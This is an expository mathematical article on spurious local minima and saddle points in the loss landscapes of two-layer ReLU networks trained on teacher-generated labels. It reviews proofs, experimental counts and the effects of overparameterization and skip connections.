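# Spurious Stationary Points in Neural-Network Training and How Proofs in Phases Handle Them

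## The population loss, its gradient flow and its stationary points

A spurious stationary point of a neural network is a setting of its weights at which training can stop even though other settings would do better. The weights are the adjustable numbers that determine which function the network computes. Training changes them to lower a loss, which measures the network's error. The usual method, gradient descent, moves the weights in small steps in the direction in which the loss falls fastest. If the loss is convex (bowl-shaped), these steps lead to the minimum from any starting point. A neural network's loss is not convex, and its slope can be zero far from the best solution. Gradient descent still trains networks successfully, for reasons that are only partly understood. Much of the exact knowledge comes from models so small that theorists can write down the loss, locate its spurious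 stationary points and follow the path of the weights by hand.

### Losses and flows

Let f(x; w) be the output of a network with weights w on the input x, and let y be the correct output, or label. With squared error, the *population loss* is

L(w) = ½ E[(f(x; w) − y)²],

where E is the expectation over the whole distribution of inputs, as if the data were infinite. The *empirical loss* puts the average over a finite training set in place of the expectation. Practitioners can only compute the empirical loss. Theorists often begin with the population loss because it does not depend on which examples happened to land in the training set. Brutzkus and Globerson (2017), in *Globally Optimal Gradient Descent for a ConvNet with Gaussian Inputs*, for instance, prove convergence for the population loss and leave finite samples to later work. (They also omit the factor ½, so their losses come out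 twice as large.)

The gradient ∇L(w) collects the partial derivatives of the loss and points uphill. *Gradient descent* with step size η repeats the update w ← w − η∇L(w). Stochastic gradient descent does the same with an estimate of the gradient from one example or a small batch. As the step size shrinks to zero, the updates trace out a smooth curve, the *gradient flow*:

dw/dt = −∇L(w).

The right-hand side is the *velocity field*, which assigns a direction and a speed to every setting of the weights. By the chain rule, the loss changes along the flow at the rate −|∇L(w)|², so it never rises, and it falls wherever the velocity is not zero. Yehudai and Shamir point out in *Learning a Single Neuron with Gradient Methods* (2020) that gradient flow is not strictly an algorithm, but it approximates gradient descent in many cases and is often easier to analyse.

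### Kinds of stationary point

A *stationary point* is a setting of the weights at which the velocity is zero. It is *spurious* if its loss is above the global minimum. The second derivatives of the loss form a matrix, the Hessian, whose eigenvalues measure curvature. If an eigenvalue is negative, the loss bends downwards along the corresponding eigenvector.

| Stationary point | Example | Near the point |
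|---|---|---|
| Global minimum | x² + y² at the origin | The function rises in every direction, and no lower value exists anywhere |
| Spurious local minimum | 3x⁴ − 4x³ − 12x² at x = −1 | The value −5 is the lowest nearby, but the function reaches −32 at x = 2 |
| Strict saddle | x² − y² at the origin | The function bends upwards along x and downwards along y |
| Non-strict saddle | x³ at the origin | The second derivative is zero, and the function falls to the left only at third order |

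Definitions of a saddle vary slightly. The textbook *Mathematical Analysis Volume II* (2023) reserves the word for stationary points that are neither minima nor maxima. Lee, Simchowitz and colleagues (2016), in *Gradient Descent Converges to Minimizers*, call any stationary point with a negative Hessian eigenvalue a strict saddle, which includes some local maxima, such as that of −x². Their definition suits the study of descent because such a maximum is no harder to leave than a saddle.

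The gradient vanishes at both strict and non-strict saddles, but the flow behaves very differently near them. On x² − y² the flow has the solution x(t) = x₀e^(−2t), y(t) = y₀e^(2t). A start with y₀ = 0 converges to the saddle, while any other start, however close to that line, moves away at an exponential rate. The *basin of attraction* of a stationary point is the set of starts from which training converges to it. Here the basin is the line y = 0, which a random start hits with probability zero. General theorems extend this result to strict saddles of smooth functions. On x³ the flow is dx/dt = −3x², with solution x(t) = x₀/(1 + 3x₀t), and every positive start converges slowly to zero, so the basin is half the line.

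The Hessian cannot always determine whether a stationary point is a saddle or a minimum. The function x³ + y², an example in *Inertial Newton Algorithms Avoiding Strict Saddle Points* (2021), has a saddle at the origin, while x⁴ + y² has its global minimum there, yet both Hessians have eigenvalues 0 and 2 at that point. Methods that use only first and second derivatives therefore cannot handle such saddles. This limitation motivates *Efficient approaches for escaping higher order saddle points in non-convex optimization* (2016).

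### Teacher, student and Gaussian inputs

Most of the exact results concern a two-layer network of ReLU neurons. The ReLU, or rectified linear unit, is the function ReLU(z) = max(0, z). The network computes

f(x) = a₁ReLU(w₁·x) + … + aₙReLU(wₙ·x),

where neuron j has a vector of input weights wⱼ and a single output weight aⱼ. A fixed network of the same form, the *teacher*, generates the labels, and the network under training, the *student*, must match it. If the student has at least as many neurons as the teacher, some setting of its weights has zero loss. Any stationary point with positive loss is then spurious, whereas with real data the lowest attainable loss is usually unknown.

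The input x has d independent Gaussian coordinates, each with mean zero and variance one. Few real data sets look like this, but theorists accept the assumption because it gives the expectation a closed form while the loss stays non-convex. Spurious local minima can persist in this setting however wide the student becomes. Zimmermann, Grillo and colleagues (2026) still work in it in *Removing Spurious Minima for Planar Features by Skip Connections*, and value it for separating the geometry of the problem from the effects of finite samples.

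The closed form comes from expanding the square in the loss. Every term is then an expectation of a product of two ReLUs, and for vectors u and v at an angle θ,

E[ReLU(u·x) ReLU(v·x)] = (|u||v|/2π)(sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ).

The formula comes from Cho and Saul's 2009 paper *Kernel Methods for Deep Learning*, which used it to design similarity measures that mimic very wide networks. In the proof, only the part of x in the plane of u and v matters. This part has a uniformly random direction φ, measured from u, and an independent length r with E[r²] = 2. Both ReLUs are active when its direction is within a right angle of both u and v, which is an arc of length π − θ. On this arc the product of the ReLUs equals |u||v|r² cos φ cos(φ − θ). The integral of the two cosines over the arc is ½(sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ), and multiplying by |u||v|E[r²] and dividing by the full circle 2π gives the formula.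 The result is |u||v|/2 for parallel vectors, |u||v|/(2π) for perpendicular ones, and zero for opposed ones, because no input activates both neurons.

Apart from the output weights, the population loss depends only on the lengths of the weight vectors and the angles between them, so the dimension d does not appear in it. These lengths and angles are the *summary statistics* of the problem. For example, a single student neuron with a thousand inputs has a thousand weights, but its length and its angle to a single teacher neuron determine its loss.

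### One student, one teacher

Take one student neuron w and one teacher neuron v of length 1, with both output weights fixed at 1. The population loss is

L(w) = |w|²/4 + 1/4 − (|w|/2π)(sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ),

and differentiation gives the velocity

dw/dt = −w/2 + ((π − θ)/2π) v + (sin θ/2π) w/|w|.

*An Analytical Formula of Population Gradient for two-layered ReLU network* (Tian, 2017) derives this gradient summed over N samples, and dividing by N gives the form here. The term −w/2 shrinks the student. The term in v pulls the student towards the teacher, in proportion to the arc on which both neurons are active. The term along w/|w| lengthens the student. At w = v the shrinking and the pull cancel, and the loss is zero.

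When the student points exactly away from the teacher (θ = π), the teacher outputs zero on every input that activates the student, so gradient flow only shrinks w. The velocity is −w/2, which gives w(t) = e^(−t/2)w(0), and the loss ¼ + |w|²/4 decreases towards ¼. The weights converge to the origin, where the student outputs zero on every input, so even this very small network has a spurious stationary point.

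The loss has a kink at the origin, so the velocity near w = 0 depends on the direction of approach, and it tends to zero only along the ray opposite the teacher. Whether a student placed exactly at the origin moves depends on the slope assigned to the ReLU at zero, which is a convention. The student stays there if the slope is zero, but Yehudai and Shamir observe that with a positive slope, an exact gradient step from the origin moves it directly toward the teacher, and some earlier convergence proofs relied on that start. The opposed student approaches the origin without ever reaching it, so the convention does not affect its trajectory. The origin is not a local minimum, because the loss falls at first order in every direction from there except directly away from the teacher.

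What happens to a student that starts slightly off the bad ray? The sideways part of the velocity gives

dθ/dt = −(π − θ) sin θ/(2π|w|),

so the angle never grows, and a student that does not start exactly opposed turns towards the teacher. Yehudai and Shamir prove that the angle never grows for every spherically symmetric input distribution, the Gaussian among them. Under a mild further condition on the spread of the inputs, they deduce exponential convergence to v from any non-zero start of length at most 2 whose angle stays clear of π. A standard Gaussian initialisation meets these conditions with a probability that approaches 1 exponentially fast in d. In two or more dimensions the bad ray itself has probability zero. In one dimension the only directions are towards the teacher and away from it, and half of all starts fail.

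Training is still slow when the student starts near the bad ray but not on it. Suppose it starts with length 1, at a small angle δ from the ray. To leading order, it shrinks to length δ/π before it turns, which takes about 2 ln(π/δ) units of time. For δ = 0.01 radians, the length drops to roughly 0.003 over about 11.5 units of time, most of it spent at a loss very near ¼. A period like this, when the loss hardly falls because the velocity is small, is called a *plateau*. Halfway through, the run is hard to distinguish from one that has failed for good.

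Tian's convergence theorem guarantees success with a probability of only about one half from small random starts. The proof tracks the distance from student to teacher and requires a start closer to the teacher than the origin is, which is true of about half of all small starts. Yehudai and Shamir tracked the angle instead, and their proof also covers the other half. The probability of one half therefore came from Tian's method of proof and is not evidence that training fails on the other starts.

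Small changes to the architecture move the bad stationary point. Brutzkus and Globerson apply one ReLU filter to k separate pieces of a Gaussian input and average the outputs. For k > 1 the origin becomes a local maximum, and a non-strict saddle appears at −((k − 1)/(k − 1 + π))v, which is about a quarter of the way from the origin to −v when k = 2. The angle to the teacher again shrinks at every step, so gradient descent also avoids this saddle unless it starts exactly opposite the teacher. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2021) show in *Learning a Single Neuron with Bias Using Gradient Descent* that adding a bias, a trainable constant inside the ReLU, produces a different set of stationary points and that gradient descent then fails in some cases.

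### Balancedness

Suppose next that the output weights train as well. Write r(x) = f(x) − y for the error. Gradient flow gives, for each neuron,

daⱼ/dt = −E[r(x) ReLU(wⱼ·x)],

dwⱼ/dt = −aⱼ E[r(x) 1(wⱼ·x > 0) x],

where 1(·) equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Multiply the equation for aⱼ by 2aⱼ, and take the inner product of the equation for wⱼ with 2wⱼ. Because 1(z > 0)z = ReLU(z), both right-hand sides become −2aⱼE[r(x) ReLU(wⱼ·x)]. The squares aⱼ² and |wⱼ|² therefore change at the same rate, and the difference aⱼ² − |wⱼ|² keeps its initial value throughout training. This conservation law is *balancedness*. It uses nothing about the Gaussian.

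*Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models* (Du, Hu and Lee, 2018) proves that, for deep ReLU networks and any differentiable loss, gradient flow keeps the difference between the squared norms of adjacent layers constant. With finite steps this holds only approximately, but the approximation can be good. In the paper's experiment, each layer of a three-layer network began with a squared norm of about 0.1, and after 10,000 steps the squared norms were 42.90, 43.76 and 43.68.

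A lemma in *Gradient flow dynamics of shallow ReLU networks for square loss* (2022) adds a consequence for signs. If a neuron starts balanced, with |aⱼ| = |wⱼ| > 0, the equality persists and neither side ever reaches zero, so the output weight can never change sign. That is a convenience in many proofs, and it can also be a trap. Return to the single Gaussian teacher with output weight 1, and start the student balanced but with a negative output weight, a = −|w|. The flow gives

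d|w|²/dt = −|w|⁴ − 2|w| E[ReLU(w·x) ReLU(v·x)].

Neither term on the right is positive, so the student shrinks to zero from every initial direction and the loss again tends to ¼. (With a trainable output weight, the gradient at the origin is zero without any convention.) If the initial sign is positive or negative with equal probability, at least half of all initializations end at the spurious point.

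Training can fail more badly under other input distributions, even with the output weight back at 1. Yehudai and Shamir construct a distribution on d points, each on its own coordinate axis, with signs chosen adversarially for the initialisation scheme. If the student is inactive on one of these points at the start, the corresponding weight has zero gradient and never changes. With probability at least 1 − e^(−d/4), this happens to at least a quarter of the weights, and the loss then always stays above 1/(8d), which is a quarter of the loss of a student with all weights zero.

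Even a single neuron has spurious stationary points, and training may avoid them almost surely, end at one half the time, or get stuck at one nearly always. We cannot tell which of these will happen just by listing the points, so for larger networks we need to ask what determines whether training reaches them.

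## Spurious local minima in two-layer ReLU networks

In two or more dimensions, a single student neuron with a fixed output weight almost surely avoids its spurious stationary point. Networks with several neurons can fail from ordinary starting points, because their loss has true local minima with values above zero, and gradient flow that starts in a region around such a minimum ends there. These minima exist even when the inputs are Gaussian, the teacher's neurons are orthogonal unit vectors, the student has as many neurons as the teacher, and all output weights are fixed at 1.

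### A computer-assisted proof for widths 6 to 20

Safran and Shamir (2017), in *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, proved that spurious local minima exist in this setting for every width from 6 to 20. The gradient has a closed form, but they had no formula for the points where it vanishes, so they ran gradient descent from random starts until the gradient was tiny and the loss had stopped well above zero. Such a point is only approximately stationary, so the proof has to show that an exact local minimum is nearby.

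The argument needs three numbers. At the computed point w, let the gradient have length at most ε and let every eigenvalue of the Hessian be at least λ > 0. Let B bound the third derivative in every direction near w. For a unit direction u and a small distance t, Taylor's theorem gives

L(w + tu) ≥ L(w) + t(λt/2 − Bt²/6 − ε).

If ε < 3λ²/(8B), the bracket is positive at some small distance r. The loss is then higher everywhere on the sphere of radius r than at its centre, so the point in the ball with the lowest loss lies strictly inside it and is a local minimum. A bound on how fast the loss can change within the ball shows that the loss at this minimum is not zero. Safran and Shamir checked these conditions in arithmetic with guaranteed precision, so rounding errors cannot invalidate the result. At width 6, the smallest eigenvalue is about 0.0047, the exact minimum lies within 1.12 × 10⁻⁷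 of the computed point, and its loss is about 0.025.

The result does not depend on the input dimension, because the same minimum persists when extra input coordinates have zero weights. The teacher's weight vectors also do not have to be exactly perpendicular. Random vectors in high dimensions are almost perpendicular and almost equal in length, and the certificate still holds under these small deviations. Nearly all random teachers of these widths therefore produce spurious minima once the dimension is high enough.

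Safran and Shamir ran gradient descent 1,000 times for each network size. Training ended in a spurious minimum in 0.3% of runs at width 6, 34.6% at width 10, 80.3% at width 15 and 94% at width 20. They found no spurious minima below width 6. The student networks that ended in one had still learned most of the task. At width 6, the loss at the spurious minimum is 0.025, compared with about 3.9 for a student that outputs zero.

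### Anti-aligned neurons and compensation

At the width-6 minimum, one student neuron has component −0.60 along the first teacher neuron and 0.22 along each of the other five. Each of the remaining five student neurons has component 0.99 along a different one of those five teacher neurons, 0.31 along the first, and −0.05 along the other four. Five teacher neurons thus have a close match, but the student neuron that should have matched the first one points away from it.

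Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli (2026), in *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape*, call such a neuron *anti-aligned*. They argue that it gets trapped because the aligned neurons shift to offset its error, which cancels the gradient that would otherwise turn it around.

A loss decomposition proved by Zimmermann and colleagues makes the mechanism easier to see. Every ReLU is the sum of an even and an odd function:

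ReLU(z) = |z|/2 + z/2.

Applied to each neuron, this splits the network into a sum of absolute values and a linear function. The Gaussian distribution is symmetric about zero, so the product of an even and an odd function averages to zero, and the loss has no cross term. With student output weights aⱼ and a teacher whose output weights are 1,

L = L_even + ⅛ |Σⱼ aⱼwⱼ − Σₘ vₘ|²,

where L_even is the loss of the network with |z|/2 in place of the ReLU.

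In L_even, a neuron and its opposite are interchangeable, so the anti-aligned neuron's component of −0.60 along the first teacher neuron is as good as +0.60. This neuron raises the loss only through the linear term, which penalizes any difference between the sum of the student's weight vectors and the sum of the teacher's. The other five neurons compensate by leaning towards the first teacher neuron. With the unrounded weights, the student's total along that teacher neuron is −0.6015 + 5 × 0.3080 = 0.94, against a target of 1, and its total along each of the other teacher neurons is 1.01. The linear term then contributes only 0.0005 to the loss of 0.025, compared with about 0.32 if the five neurons did not lean.

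To escape, the anti-aligned neuron would have to turn around while the other five straighten. The student's total overshoots if that neuron starts turning alone and falls short if the others straighten first. Small coordinated moves also increase the loss, because the Hessian is positive in every direction.

Experiments with other activation functions fit this explanation. Huang and colleagues found anti-aligned neurons with a leaky ReLU, which has a small slope for negative inputs, but none with the error function, an S-shaped curve. The error function is odd, so it has no even part that could make a neuron pointing the wrong way useful. However, they tried only a few random starts with the error function.

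The 36 weights of the width-6 minimum take just five distinct values because of a symmetry. Relabelling the teacher and student neurons in the same way does not change the loss. All 720 relabellings of six neurons preserve the global minimum at which each student neuron equals its teacher neuron. Only the 120 that leave the missed teacher neuron in place preserve the spurious minimum. Arjevani and Field classified spurious minima by the relabellings that preserve them in *On the Principle of Least Symmetry Breaking in Shallow ReLU Models* (2019). These minima tend to keep much of the teacher's symmetry.

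Because so much symmetry leaves few unknowns at any width, Arjevani and Field could calculate the Hessian's eigenvalues for whole families of minima. In a 2021 paper they showed that most eigenvalues lie near small positive constants, while some, whose number is proportional to the dimension, grow linearly with the dimension. To leading order, the spurious minima they studied have the same spectrum as the global minimum, so local curvature is of little use in judging whether a run has succeeded.

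### Families of minima

Wider students can have several anti-aligned neurons at once. To find these minima systematically, Huang and colleagues replace the weights by their summary statistics. The matrix Q holds the inner products between student neurons, Qᵢⱼ = wᵢ·wⱼ, and the matrix R holds those between student and teacher neurons, Rᵢₘ = wᵢ·vₘ. (They divide both by the dimension, which only changes the scale.) The gradient flow of the weights gives

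dRᵢₘ/dt = −E[r(x) 1(wᵢ·x > 0) (vₘ·x)],

dQᵢⱼ/dt = −E[r(x) 1(wᵢ·x > 0) (wⱼ·x)] − E[r(x) 1(wⱼ·x > 0) (wᵢ·x)].

The error r(x) is a signed sum of ReLUs, so each expectation splits into terms of the form E[1(u·x > 0)(p·x) ReLU(z·x)], where u, p and z are student or teacher vectors. To compute such an expectation, take the velocity of a single student neuron u with teacher z, add its pulling and lengthening terms, and take the inner product of the sum with p. The result depends on the vectors only through their inner products, so the current values of Q and R determine how Q and R change, and the equations don't involve the input dimension.

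Both right-hand sides are zero at a stationary point of the weights. Conversely, if Q and R are not changing, neither is the loss, and under gradient flow this happens only where the gradient is zero. For a student and teacher of width 17, this leaves 442 unknowns, whatever the input dimension.

Symmetry reduces them much further if all aligned neurons behave alike and all anti-aligned neurons behave alike. An aligned neuron then has one overlap with its own teacher neuron, a second with the other matched teacher neurons and a third with the missed ones. An anti-aligned neuron also has three overlaps. Each group has one squared length and one inner product between its neurons, and there is one inner product between neurons of different groups. This gives eleven equations in eleven unknowns, which Huang and colleagues solve numerically for each number of anti-aligned neurons. More anti-aligned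 neurons require more compensation, and beyond some number the configuration is no longer stable.

They compared these solutions with 10,000 training runs from random starts for a teacher of width 17. The final losses clustered at separate levels, close to the losses that the equations predict. The table shows where the runs ended for students with the same width as the teacher and for students with one or two extra neurons.

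| Anti-aligned neurons | Student width 17 | Student width 18 | Student width 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (global minimum) | 13.09% | 59.29% | 99.63% |
| 1 | 27.52% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| 2 | 29.05% | 2.10% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 18.94% | 10.83% | 0.31% |
| 4 | 7.55% | 8.99% | 0.00% |

At equal width, the most common outcome is two anti-aligned neurons, and only about one run in eight succeeds. The columns don't add up to 100% because the table omits some runs, including almost a fifth of those at width 18. The omitted runs presumably had more anti-aligned neurons or had not converged.

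The success rates for the wider students are uncertain because the paper gives other values elsewhere. It also reports 57.50% and 64.18% for width 18, and 77.50% for width 19. The improvement from 17 to 18 neurons is large whichever figure is used. For width 19, the higher rate fits better with the earlier experiments of Safran and Shamir, who found no spurious minimum in 1,000 runs at the same widths.

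The predicted losses match the observed ones, which is good evidence that the families are real. It does not prove that the list is complete, because Huang and colleagues took the two-group pattern from the runs. The pattern also holds outside the idealised equations. When they started from actual weight vectors in 196, 392 and 784 dimensions, with teachers that were only roughly perpendicular, the losses spread out around each level but stayed centred on the predicted values.

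Training the output weights as well made no difference at equal width, where 13.24% of runs succeeded. Huang and colleagues also tried to block compensation by keeping the student neurons perpendicular and of fixed length. The separate loss levels disappeared, as their explanation predicts. However, at width 17 the constrained student failed to learn the teacher at all, with final losses around 0.22. The constraint therefore eliminates the families, but the experiment cannot show that compensation was the only obstacle to learning.

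### What an extra neuron changes

Judging by the counts, even one extra neuron seems to help a great deal. Safran, Yehudai and Shamir (2020) explain part of the effect in *The Effects of Mild Over-parameterization on the Optimization Landscape*. Splitting one neuron w at a spurious local minimum into two neurons αw and (1 − α)w, with α between 0 and 1, leaves the network's function unchanged and gives another stationary point. But in the wider student, one part can now shift by εu and the other by −εu, for some unit vector u, which was impossible in the narrower one.

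Whether this move lowers the loss depends on the block of the original Hessian that belongs to the neuron w. For Gaussian inputs this block is ½I + H′. The term ½I comes from the neuron's own squared output, and H′ comes from its interaction with the other student neurons and the teacher. Along the new move, the second derivative of the loss is

uᵀH′u / (α(1 − α)).

The term ½I cancels because the two parts still add up to w. H′ can have a negative eigenvalue even at a local minimum, where ½I + H′ cannot. If H′ has one, the split turns the minimum into a strict saddle.

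Safran and colleagues prove that, when the student is no wider than the teacher, at least one neuron has this property at every spurious minimum where the lengths of the student neurons add up to at most the teacher's width. They could not prove that this condition always holds, but they tested it at every width from 6 to 100, with 500 ordinary runs per width and 100 more from very large starting weights. Every minimum they found met the condition; at the width-6 minimum described above, the lengths add up to 5.98. Every neuron at these minima had the property, so it did not matter which one they split.

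Zimmermann and colleagues prove that, in three or more input dimensions, a local minimum with a neuron of zero output weight always has zero loss. Such a neuron can turn slightly without changing the loss. If any error remains, the neuron's output weight can then grow with whichever sign reduces that error.

These results concern minima carried over from a narrower network into a wider one. They don't rule out new minima in the wider network, and the experiments show that these exist. The next table gives the share of runs that ended at spurious minima in Safran and Shamir's 2017 experiments and in Huang and colleagues' 2026 experiments.

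| Teacher width | Equal width, 2017 | Equal width, 2026 | One extra neuron, 2017 | One extra neuron, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 12.6% | 13.16% | 0.1% | 0.07% |
| 10 | 34.6% | 33.27% | 0.1% | 1.93% |
| 12 | 58.5% | 54.62% | 0.3% | 5.74% |
| 15 | 80.3% | 77.99% | 10.1% | 18.12% |
| 17 | 89.7% | 86.79% | 20.9% | 36.88% |
| 19 | 93.4% | 92.54% | 49.1% | 51.46% |

The two sets agree well at equal width but less well with an extra neuron, where the later counts are mostly higher. This may be because the 2017 study certified each minimum individually, and so did not count very slow runs as trapped. In both sets, one extra neuron almost removes the problem for narrow teachers, but by width 19 about half of the runs fail again.

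Huang and colleagues find that the extra neuron removes the family of minima with one anti-aligned neuron, but families with two or more anti-aligned neurons persist in altered form. In these altered minima, the extra neuron has weight of its own, so they do not come from splitting a neuron in an equal-width minimum.

The first family may not disappear at every width. For a teacher of width 8 and a student of width 9, Safran and Shamir certified a minimum with seven aligned student neurons and two that both point away from the eighth teacher neuron. This looks like the one-neuron family with an extra neuron. The two neurons are about 40 degrees apart, so this minimum is not a split copy. Only one run in 1,000 ended at this minimum, which may be why such minima are easy to miss.

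Extra neurons also have a drawback, because they can make the loss non-convex near its global minima. Safran and colleagues show that the loss is zero exactly when every student neuron is a non-negative multiple of some teacher neuron and the multiples of each teacher neuron add up to 1. At equal width, these solutions are isolated points, one for each way of pairing students with teachers. Every eigenvalue of the Hessian there is at least ¼ − 1/(2π), or about 0.09, so the loss is bowl-shaped around each solution. With an extra neuron, two students can share a teacher in any proportion, so the solutions form continuous families. Safran and colleagues prove that points of negative curvature then lie arbitrarily close to every global minimum at which all student neurons are non-zero.

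The *Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) inequality* also fails near these minima. It requires the squared gradient to be at least a constant times the excess loss, which would guarantee exponential convergence. Suppose two student neurons share the teacher neuron v and sit at v/2 + εu and v/2 − εu, with u perpendicular to v. Their sum differs from the teacher's output only on inputs close to the boundary where v switches on. Those inputs have probability of order ε, and the error on them is also of order ε, so the loss is of order ε³. The gradient is of order ε², so its square is of order ε⁴. As ε shrinks, the squared gradient becomes negligible compared with the loss, which is why extra neurons can slow the last stretch of training.

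Safran and colleagues show that the loss still curves upwards in most directions away from such a minimum. The exceptions are directions in which the displacements of student neurons that share a teacher neuron nearly cancel.

### A trap that survives every width

Safran and Shamir conjectured that a sufficiently wide student might have no spurious minima. The conjecture seems to be open for perpendicular teachers but is false for general ones. Zimmermann and colleagues give a counterexample with two input dimensions and three teacher neurons, which have length 1 and point at 0°, 150° and 240°. For every student width of three or more, the loss has a spurious local minimum at which all student output weights are positive.

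At width three, the minimum has student neurons at about 320°, 190° and 65°, with strengths (output weight times length) of roughly 1.00, 1.39 and 0.60. The neuron at 65° points almost exactly away from the teacher neuron at 240°, and the other two compensate as before. The teacher's vectors add up to (−0.37, −0.37) and the student's to (−0.35, −0.34). The loss is about 0.004, nearly all of it from the even part.

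The existence proof follows Safran and Shamir's approach, but it bounds the Hessian from below throughout a box of weights around the computed point, so it needs no third derivative. The proof assistant Lean checked the calculation in exact rational arithmetic. The teacher's output has a crease along the line where its neuron at 0° switches on. No student neuron in the box has its crease on that line, so the student and teacher functions cannot be equal and the loss is positive.

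To reach larger widths, Zimmermann and colleagues split the neuron at 65° into as many parallel copies as they need. Why does this split not create a saddle? Consider the function

F(γ) = 2π E[r(x) ReLU(e(γ)·x)],

where e(γ) is the unit vector at angle γ. It measures how fast the loss would change if we added a weak new neuron at that angle. At a stationary point with positive output weights, F and its slope are zero at the angle of every student neuron. Now split one neuron and rotate the copies slightly apart, keeping their weighted average angle fixed. If F curves upwards at that angle, the copies move to places where F is positive, and the loss rises. If F curves downwards, the loss falls and the split point is a saddle. Zimmermann and colleagues prove that upward curvature is enough to keep the split point a local minimum against all small changes, including those that alter the other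 neurons.

In the plane, this test is the same as checking the sign of H′, so the two results about width are compatible. The second derivative of F at the three student neurons is about −0.30, −0.64 and 0.22, in the order listed above. Splitting the neuron at 320° or 190° therefore turns the minimum into a saddle, while splitting the nearly opposed neuron at 65° preserves the minimum. Safran and colleagues prove that some neuron can be split to create a saddle, and this holds in the example even though their theorem assumes perpendicular teachers. The example does not follow the stronger pattern in their experiments, where splitting any neuron created a saddle.

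The counterexample shows that the minima exist, but not that training often finds them. For a wide student to reach one, almost all of its neurons have to gather in one direction, which may be rare from a random start. Theorems that guarantee success for infinitely wide students assume an initialisation that spreads neurons over all directions, so they do not conflict with the counterexample.

Some clustering is unavoidable in two dimensions, however. Zimmermann and colleagues prove that a stationary point with positive output weights has at most twice as many distinct student directions as the teacher has neurons. With a three-neuron teacher, a thousand-neuron student therefore has at most six distinct directions at any such point, whether the point is good or bad.

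### Adding a linear skip connection

A *linear skip connection* adds a trainable linear function b·x to the network's output, bypassing the ReLUs. In the decomposition above, it takes over the linear term. For a teacher without a skip of its own, the loss becomes

L = L_even + ½ |b − b*|², where b* = ½(Σₘ vₘ − Σⱼ aⱼwⱼ).

The skip can correct the linear part by moving b to b*, whatever the neurons' weights are, so every local minimum has b = b* and only L_even remains to be minimised over the neurons. An anti-aligned neuron is then no worse than an aligned one, and the other neurons don't have to compensate for it.

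Zimmermann and colleagues prove that this removes every spurious local minimum at which the student's output weights are non-negative, including the one that otherwise exists however wide the student is. They assume that the teacher's output weights are positive, that its neurons lie in a common plane and that the student is at least as wide as the teacher. Every local minimum with non-negative student output weights then has zero loss. The input may have any dimension, because at such a minimum every student neuron with a non-zero output weight lies in the space spanned by the teacher's neurons.

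The proof assumes that a spurious minimum exists and derives a contradiction. A neuron with zero output weight would force zero loss, so all output weights must be positive. Since replacing a neuron with its opposite leaves L_even unchanged, only the line through each neuron matters. Zimmermann and colleagues show that there must be a teacher line between any two neighbouring student lines, and that the even version of F curves downwards at every student line. Rotating two student neurons on the same line apart could then lower the loss, so each student neuron must have its own line. A student with n neurons therefore needs at least n teacher lines, which is impossible if the student is wider than the teacher. If the widths are equal, student and teacher lines alternate around the circle. For this case, Zimmermann and colleagues construct a path along which the loss curves downwards, by rotating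 all the student neurons in the same direction while changing their strengths.

The alternating order of lines exists only in a plane. Three or more perpendicular teacher neurons cannot lie in one plane, so the theorem does not cover the minima that Safran and Shamir certified at widths 6 to 20. Zimmermann and colleagues conjecture that the skip removes spurious minima for non-planar teachers too, but they have no replacement for the planar argument.

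Even where the theorem applies, training can still encounter saddle points. Suppose the teacher is a single neuron of length 1 and the student has one neuron and a skip. The gradient of the loss is zero when the student neuron is perpendicular to the teacher and has strength 2/π, and the skip is at b*. The loss there is 1/8 − 1/(2π²), about 0.074, and tilting the neuron to either side lowers it.

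## Saddles, plateaus and what general theorems say about avoiding them

Saddles are common in neural-network losses because a network inherits the stationary points of every narrower network. At these points, some neurons duplicate others or contribute nothing. General theorems guarantee that gradient descent almost never converges to a strict saddle, but they do not cover several other kinds of stationary point that networks have.

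### Splitting a neuron

Splitting a neuron into several copies turns a stationary point of a network into a stationary point of a wider network. This holds for a network f(x) = a₁σ(w₁·x) + … + aₙσ(wₙ·x) with trainable output weights and a smooth activation function σ, such as tanh, in place of the ReLU. If the original neuron has input weights w and output weight a, each copy keeps the input weights w, and copy i has the output weight cᵢa, where the coefficients cᵢ add up to 1. The split doesn't change the network's function or its error r(x). The derivative of the loss with respect to each copy's output weight is therefore still E[r(x)σ(w·x)], and the gradient with respect to copy i's input weights is cᵢ times the original neuron's gradient. All of these are zero because the original network is at a stationary point.

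The coefficients may be negative, so two copies turn one stationary point into an infinite line of them, and three copies turn it into a plane. Fukumizu and Amari described such lines in *Local Minima and Plateaus in Hierarchical Structures of Multilayer Perceptrons* (2000) and found that segments of these lines can consist of local minima. Ding, Li and Sun determine which points are minima and which are saddles, for any number of copies, in *A Geometric Characterization of the Stationary Plateau for Two-Layer Neural Networks* (2026). Their theorems concern the empirical loss.

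The answer depends on a matrix that they call the *inner Hessian*:

H_in = a E[r(x) σ″(w·x) xxᵀ].

This is the part of the neuron's Hessian block that comes from the curvature of the activation function. It has the same role as the matrix H′ in the ReLU splits of Safran and colleagues. Suppose two copies have coefficients c and 1 − c, and shift their input weights by εu/c and −εu/(1 − c). The shifts cancel in the network's output to first order, so to leading order the loss changes by

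ε² uᵀH_in u / (2c(1 − c)).

The denominator is positive when both coefficients are positive, and negative when one is negative. The same inner Hessian can therefore produce minima on one stretch of the line and saddles on another. The table gives the outcome when the original point is a local minimum with positive loss.

| Inner Hessian | Both coefficients positive | One coefficient negative | One coefficient zero |
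|---|---|---|---|
| All eigenvalues positive | Local minima | Saddles | Saddles |
| All eigenvalues negative | Saddles | Local minima | Saddles |
| Eigenvalues of both signs | Saddles | Saddles | Saddles |
| Zero, because small changes to w leave the neuron's output unchanged | Local minima | Local minima | Local minima |

With more than two copies, minima in the first row require all coefficients to be positive, and minima in the second row require one positive coefficient and the rest negative. Any other choice, such as 0.5, 0.7 and −0.2, gives a saddle whenever the inner Hessian is not zero. If the original point is a saddle, so are all its splits, because the wider network can follow any path that lowers the narrower network's loss.

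The saddles in the last column, which lie between the minima and the strict saddles on the line, are non-strict. A copy with output weight zero can shift its input weights by a small vector d and take over a small share δ of the output weight, while the other copy shifts slightly to compensate. The loss then changes by about ½δ dᵀH_in d, a third-order term that is negative for one sign of δ. The second-order terms are the same as at the original minimum, so the Hessian has no negative eigenvalue.

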